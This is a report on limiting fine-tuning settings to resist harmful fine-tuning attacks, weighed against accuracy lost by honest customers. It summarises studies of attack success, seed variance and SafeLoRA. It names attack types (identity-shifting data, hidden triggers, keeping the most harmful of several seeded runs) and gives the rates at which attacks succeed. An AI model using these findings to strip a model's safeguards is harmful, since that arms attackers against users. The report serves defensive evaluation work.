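A limit that lowers attack success by a few percentage points may have had no effect, because otherwise identical jobs with different random seeds can differ by that much. Fraser and colleagues trained a 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model and a 7-billion-weight Mistral model on Dolly and on an equally large sample of Alpaca. They repeated each job with five seeds, which change random details such as the order of the examples. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful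 requests, depending only on the seed.

That was the widest spread they found. If it were typical, a provider would need about ten jobs at each setting to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points, and about three to detect a difference of ten. Many of the experiments on training settings ran each job only once.

The same model can also score differently from one test to the next, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. When Fraser and colleagues tested the same models five times at a temperature of 0.7, the results generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. When asked for the meanest possible message about Asian students, one tuned Llama model criticised the user for the request on one attempt and wrote xenophobic abuse on another. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the tuned Llama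 models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

Some seeds produce more harmful models than others, so an attacker can run several jobs and keep the most harmful result. OpenAI's service let Fraser and colleagues choose the seed, which effectively makes the seed another open setting. A few unlucky answers during testing can also give a model a bad score, but they don't make the model more useful to an attacker.

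The second kind of variation can make a search overstate the worst case, because the search picks the highest of many uncertain scores. If 40 attacks were equally strong and each measurement had a standard error of three percentage points, the highest score would be about six points too high. This error is too small to explain the scores Hossain and colleagues found, which were mostly far above those of the original models, but it could easily affect a comparison between two similar caps.

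### What a sound test would include

To test a proposed limit, a provider should run the same search for attacks with and without it, using the same number of fine-tuning jobs each time. The training files should include the strongest known attacks, such as openly harmful examples, identity-shifting examples, examples with harmless content chosen for the damage they do, and hidden triggers. The search should also try several jobs in a row on the same model. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends trying learning rates ranging from too low to teach the model anything to high enough to ruin it, and including attacks designed by someone who knows how the defence works.

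The provider should then repeat the strongest attacks with new seeds and with harmful requests not used in the search. It should also measure general ability on a large enough test. Hossain and colleagues used 560 MMLU-Pro questions. For a model that gets 45% of them right, losing a tenth of its score is a drop of 4.5 percentage points, only about twice the standard error, so some attacks will be misjudged by chance as meeting or missing the floor.

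The score also depends on the judge. Hossain and colleagues scored the same answers from the attacked Llama 3 chat model with two versions of StrongREJECT, and the averages were 0.85 and 0.76. A provider should use the same judge for both searches and preferably check the result with a second judge.

Testing a small model in place of the one customers will use could mislead. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model scored 0.76 on average, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-weight version. The two refused about equally often, and the smaller one scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were less specific and convincing.

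Outside researchers can only partly test this on a live service. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Dolly and Alpaca, it became less harmful, although both datasets had made the open-weight models more harmful. They suspect that OpenAI was applying other safeguards during training or afterwards. Only the provider can switch those off and measure the effect of limiting settings alone.

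## What do honest customers lose?

Most honest customers would lose little if the provider chose the batch size and adapter size for them. But some could lose much of the accuracy they are paying for if the provider capped the learning rate tightly enough to hold back an attacker. A tight cap on epochs would mainly hurt customers who want a model to memorise new facts, and it might not make the model any safer.

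### Accuracy and safety, epoch by epoch

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned four open-weight models and measured accuracy and safety after every epoch. The models had 1 billion to 8 billion weights. The researchers used five harmless datasets: Alpaca's general instructions, school mathematics problems, science questions with worked answers, multiple-choice science questions, and true-or-false questions about a passage. For each model and dataset, they tried adapter ranks of 16 and 64, with adapters on either two kinds of attention matrix or all the main weight matrices. Each of the 80 jobs ran for five epochs. To measure safety, they used Llama Guard to judge the models' answers to 1,840 harmful requests.

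On the four datasets with checkable answers, accuracy rose throughout training for nearly every model and usually peaked in the last epoch. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended up about as safe as they had started, and only the smallest model was more harmful on average.

A cap of one or two epochs could therefore stop a job when the model is close to its most harmful and less accurate than it would be with more training. But the learning rate in these jobs declined steadily over all five epochs, so a model saved after one epoch had trained at nearly the full rate. In a job planned to last one epoch, the rate would fall before the end, and the final model might be safer. The researchers also used only one learning rate, 0.0002, which is 20 times the rate Huang and colleagues recommend, so the early rise in harmfulness might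 be smaller at a lower rate.

The result also depends on the test. After training on mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was much safer than before on one set of harmful requests but less safe on another.

Some of the harmfulness scores were wrong. Models trained to answer with a single letter or word did the same when given harmful requests. One answered "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder. Llama Guard labelled many such answers unsafe, although they would help nobody. After training on the multiple-choice questions, the 4-billion-weight Qwen model had a harmfulness rate of 48.7%, much of which probably came from this mistake. A provider that relied on a judge like this could block an honest customer from deploying a good classifier.

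Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested SafeLoRA, a repair that a provider could apply after a fine-tuning job instead of limiting the job's settings. SafeLoRA finds the directions in which alignment training moved the original weights. Where the adapter's changes differ too much from those directions, SafeLoRA keeps only the part of the changes that lies along them. Each cell of the table gives accuracy on the customer's task, then the harmfulness rate. The fine-tuned columns show the most accurate version the researchers found.

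| Task and model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary LoRA | SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 9.7%, 9.4% | 35.8%, 11.2% | 32.7%, 7.2% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 45.9%, 5.1% | 68.5%, 6.9% | 67.8%, 3.2% |
| Mathematics, Qwen 3, 4 billion | 57.7%, 27.0% | 72.8%, 8.5% | 79.1%, 6.9% |
| Mathematics, Qwen 3, 8 billion | 44.4%, 6.8% | 76.8%, 7.0% | 81.6%, 5.9% |
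| Science, Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 26.1%, 9.4% | 55.4%, 10.8% | 47.4%, 8.3% |
| Science, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48.1%, 5.1% | 74.1%, 3.6% | 69.9%, 6.7% |
| Science, Qwen 3, 4 billion | 29.5%, 27.0% | 75.3%, 14.2% | 76.8%, 8.3% |
| Science, Qwen 3, 8 billion | 23.7%, 6.8% | 77.7%, 5.7% | 75.9%, 9.7% |

SafeLoRA lowered the small Llama model's science accuracy by 8 percentage points. It helped both Qwen models in mathematics, but made both 8-billion-weight models more harmful after science training. Choosing the safest version instead of the most accurate could reduce accuracy far more. For the larger Llama model in mathematics, the safest version solved 49.7% of problems, barely more than before fine-tuning, and lowered the harmfulness rate by less than a percentage point.

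### The price of gentler settings

The safer settings that Kim and colleagues found for training on Dolly also made models answer fewer harmless questions. Qwen 2.5's attack success rate fell by 50 percentage points, but the share of harmless prompts it answered also fell, from 88.57% to 80.00%. These prompts were complicated and came from the same collection as the disguised harmful requests, so they are harder than most users' questions. The table also includes the researchers' method of averaging weights during training.

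| Model | Harmless prompts answered, standard settings | Best settings | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 80.5% | 74.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 88.6% | 80.0% | 87.6% |
| Phi-3, 3 billion | 82.9% | 77.6% | 78.6% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 210 prompts, so the drop for Llama is 12 answers and could be due to chance. But all three models changed in the same direction, which we would expect if gentler training preserved some of the original model's caution along with its refusals.

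Results on other measures were mixed. All three models did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, with Qwen's score rising from 32.5 to 42.6. On MT-Bench, the conversation test, Llama 2's score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 after training on Dolly but fell from 4.98 to 4.67 after training on Alpaca. A customer would probably not notice differences that small.

Finding the settings itself costs money. Trying three learning rates with three batch sizes takes nine jobs, which would cost $157 at the $17.42 a job that Fraser and colleagues paid. The customer would still have to test the safety of all nine models. A large company could easily afford this, but few small ones would know they needed to do it.

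### How much does each setting matter?

The learning rate matters most. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, trained the 1-billion-weight Gemma 3 model on 100,000 mathematics problems with a rank-128 adapter. The table shows the share of test problems the model solved, averaged over three runs.

| Learning rate | Batch size 16 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
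| 0.00001 | 9.8% | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| 0.00002 | 11.2% | 9.1% | 7.0% |
| 0.0002 | 20.0% | 17.5% | 15.9% |
| 0.0006 | 18.0% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| 0.001 | 11.7% | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| 0.002 | 1.5% | 13.3% | 17.0% |

With the right learning rate, every batch size tested below 256 gave an accuracy of about 20%. A provider could therefore fix the batch size anywhere in this range with almost no loss of accuracy for the customer, as long as it adjusted the learning rate to match. At 256 and above, accuracy declined even with the best learning rate. Thinking Machines similarly found that large batches can hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and that a higher rank doesn't help. These losses limit how large a batch size a provider could set to protect safety.

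A strict learning-rate cap would hurt honest customers much more. In the tests of PATCHER, a cap of 0.00001 stopped a rank-32 attack almost completely, but at about that rate Gemma solved no more than 10% of the problems here. Gemma did best at rates of 0.0002 or higher, while the same attack usually succeeded at 0.00005. The models and adapters differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that a rate low enough to stop attacks can be far too low for ordinary work. Customers could train for longer to compensate, but attackers could do the same.

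The effect was smaller for code. With a batch size of 16, Llama 2 solved 30.7% of programming problems at a learning rate of 0.00002 and 37.6% at its best rate, about 0.0001. At 0.001 it solved none. A cap just below the rate that ruins the model would not hurt honest customers, and would stop some of them from ruining a model by mistake.

The learning rate hardly affected how well a small Qwen model followed instructions. After training on Alpaca, the model scored between 26.6% and 28.2% at every rate from 0.000002 to 0.0006. The lowest of these rates would barely have changed the model, so training on Alpaca probably did little to improve its score at any rate. Customers whose data helps this little lose nothing from a low cap on the learning rate, but they don't gain much from fine-tuning either.

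The best learning rate also depends on the size of the dataset and the rank of the adapter. Lee, Ko and colleagues found that a job with 5,000 examples needed about three times the rate of one with 395,000, and that a rank-4 adapter needed 5.6 times the rate of a rank-256 adapter. However, they raised α in line with the rank, which makes the steps larger. With α fixed, Thinking Machines found that the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) derives both patterns mathematically. In some set-ups the best rate falls in proportion as the rank rises, and in others it stays the same. If a provider chooses a set-up where it stays the same, customers can change the rank without having to search for a new learning rate.

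Some variants of LoRA learn faster than ordinary LoRA at low learning rates. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a model trained with ordinary LoRA at a learning rate of one millionth solved 52.8% of school mathematics problems. With the variant LoRA-GA, whose initial gradients are about 100 times larger, the model solved 64.1%. A provider could use a variant like this so that honest customers lose less under a low cap on the learning rate, but it would presumably speed up attacks too.

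### Which tasks need large adapters or long training?

Customers who want a particular tone or format, or a text classifier, can usually manage with a small adapter and a few epochs. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning problems. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts models, reported that adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning at writing clinical notes, even with 30,000 long examples. With that much data, ranks 1 and 4 had begun to perform worse.

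Training for longer or using a larger adapter can lower accuracy. In *Aplaud* (2026), which adapts models to individual users, extending training from five epochs to ten lowered accuracy on one dataset from 78.6% to 76.9%. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) cites an experiment in which doubling the adapter's rank from 16 to 32 lowered a Phi-3 model's accuracy on commonsense questions from 81.8% to 80.3%.

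But a simple task can still need a lot of data. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha describe a classifier that Airbnb uses to check content against its rules on pricing and payment. They trained a small Gemma model on hundreds of thousands of examples. Its F1 score, which reflects both the share of violations the model catches and the share of its alarms that are correct, rose from 0.563 to 0.902. One pass through 200,000 examples takes 3,125 steps at a batch size of 64, far more than a cap of a few hundred steps would allow.

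Customers who want to teach a model new facts need to train for many epochs. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used OpenAI's and Google's services to teach models recent news, invented people, and changes to medical guidelines and software. They kept the default learning rate and varied only the number of epochs. OpenAI's models took 10 to 20 epochs to memorise the examples, and their answers to new questions about the same facts kept improving up to 30 epochs. Training on 150 examples for 20 epochs takes 3,000 steps at the study's batch size of 1. The three-epoch cap that would have weakened the identity-shifting attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would probably have made this training useless.

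These customers would not always lose much. GPT-4o mini answered 98% of reworded news questions correctly, but GPT-4o answered only 56%. One model learned that the temperature at a baseball game in September 2024 was 103 degrees Fahrenheit, then gave the same answer when asked about that day in 2030. Google's Gemini 1.5 models memorised at most 5% of the facts about the news and fictional people, even after 30 epochs. Wu and colleagues think Google's tuning method was too weak to overcome the models' tendency to refuse such questions, so a service can fail honest customers even with a generous epoch limit.

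A moderate rank seems to be enough for new knowledge, at least in small models. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), the smallest adapters learned slightly less about recent events than full training did, while larger adapters matched full training. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model's accuracy at choosing software tools peaked at rank 32, but smaller adapters preserved more of its general knowledge. Teaching a model a new language probably requires a higher rank, because it usually takes a very large dataset. Thinking Machines found that LoRA falls behind full training when the data exceeds what the adapter can store.

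LoRA may be unable to teach models multi-step procedures, whatever the rank. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, trained models to guide customers through booking a trip, fixing a problem with Zoom or making an insurance claim. A judging model rated how correctly the trained models followed each procedure, on a scale of 1 to 5. For insurance claims, the most complicated task, full fine-tuning scored 4.47, LoRA at rank 32 scored 1.90 and LoRA at rank 128 scored 2.10. The gap was much smaller for Zoom support, where the scores were 4.50, 3.99 and 4.14 respectively.

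To explain this, the researchers examined the weight changes from full fine-tuning and found that the best rank-128 approximation would capture only about half of them. But a different low-rank change might produce the same behavior. The researchers also tried only one learning rate for the adapters. On the travel task, scores fell as the rank rose from 32 to 128, which could mean the rate was too high for the larger adapters. Even so, the gap on insurance claims is large enough that a company automating a complicated procedure should try full fine-tuning, which a service that trains only adapters can't offer.

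Customers who use reinforcement fine-tuning, by contrast, would lose almost nothing from a rank limit. Thinking Machines matched full fine-tuning on mathematics with a rank-1 adapter, and they think this is because the model learns so little from each attempt. If each answer is simply right or wrong, it provides at most one bit of information. Ten thousand problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama has about 3 million parameters to store them in. A reinforcement attack probably doesn't need a large adapter either.

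Honest customers lose more when a provider limits which layers they can train. Thinking Machines found that adapters on only the attention matrices learned less than adapters on the layers that process each token separately, even with about the same number of trainable weights. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* found in its experiments that attention-only adapters made a model's refusals easier to repair, so a provider would have to weigh that benefit against slower learning for all customers.

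### Defaults, ranges and exceptions

A safe default is the least restrictive kind of limit, because customers who need a different setting can override it. Many will keep the default, since even specialists often don't tune the learning rate. Lee, Ko and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on LoRA methods and found that 46 used a fixed rate. A default chosen for both safety and accuracy would therefore protect many honest customers.

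The provider could also choose the settings for each job. Thinking Machines tested learning rates on 14 Llama and Qwen models and fitted a formula that predicts the best rate from a model's family and the width of its layers. A provider could start from such a prediction, adjust it for the size of the customer's file, and run several jobs with different settings. It could then test each resulting model on harmful requests and on examples the customer had set aside, and deliver the one with the best combination of results. This would spare customers the search but multiply the provider's computing costs, which it would presumably pass on to them.

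Allowing a narrow range of learning rates leaves customers some control. At a batch size of 64, Gemma's accuracy in mathematics stayed within a percentage point of its best at learning rates from about 0.0004 to 0.001. If the provider chose the base rate well, letting customers multiply it by anything from 0.5 to 2 would cover most of that range. This limit would protect customers from their own mistakes, but it would hardly hinder attackers, because a range centred on what works for honest customers will often include rates at which attacks also work.

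If the provider wants a tighter limit, it could allow exceptions on request. Customers with hundreds of facts to teach or a complicated procedure to automate could explain what they need, and staff could check their data, as OpenAI's staff did in its assisted programme. This works best if few customers need exceptions. Otherwise the reviews would be expensive and slow, and small companies might give up before they got an answer.

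Mixing safety examples into the customer's data might cost less than keeping the weights close to the original. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, compared the two. In the version that limits distance, training minimises the loss on the customer's data subject to

distance from the original weights ≤ ε

One paper proves that if fine-tuning keeps the model's weights within a distance ε of their original values, the loss on safety data can rise by at most L × ε, where L measures how steeply that loss can rise near the original weights. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee but leaves less room to learn the task. In the paper's experiments on Llama 2, limiting distance held back learning more than mixing in examples from the earlier training did. Mixing held back learning least when the customer's data was code,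 which had little in common with those examples. However, the experiments used general instructions as "safety" data and measured loss rather than harmful answers.

Using safety examples can also make a model less helpful. Kim and colleagues tried a method that, like SafeGrad, uses them to correct the customer's gradient. It cut Llama 2's attack success rate on plain requests to 0.6%, but the model answered only 67.6% of the harmless prompts, fewer than with the best settings.

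### Do customers go elsewhere?

There is little evidence that customers leave a service because it won't let them change a setting. Airbnb trains and hosts its own classifier for reasons that looser training limits would not have addressed. The company needs an answer within 200 milliseconds, and Gibson and Elmalaha found that two leading proprietary models typically took about 900, while their own took 35. At thousands of requests a minute, the proprietary models would also have cost about a hundred times as much as running one graphics processor. Airbnb also wanted a numerical score so that it could choose how cautious the classifier should be.

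Thinking Machines Lab reports growing use of Tinker, the service where customers write their own training program. Its first users were researchers who wanted control over training without managing the hardware, and large companies followed. Thinking Machines Lab has added more than 20 open-weight models since launch. It does not say how many customers came from closed services. OpenAI's decision to end self-serve fine-tuning has given OpenAI's customers a much stronger reason to leave than any limit on epochs.

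Customers with their own engineers and an unusual need, such as full fine-tuning, are the most likely to leave a hosted service over a restricted setting. Whether their leaving matters for safety depends on what they are building. A classifier that returns only a score can lose its refusals without much harm. But a company training a public chatbot may have to do its own safety testing after it leaves, so a limit that drives it away could give its users a less safe model than a looser limit would have.
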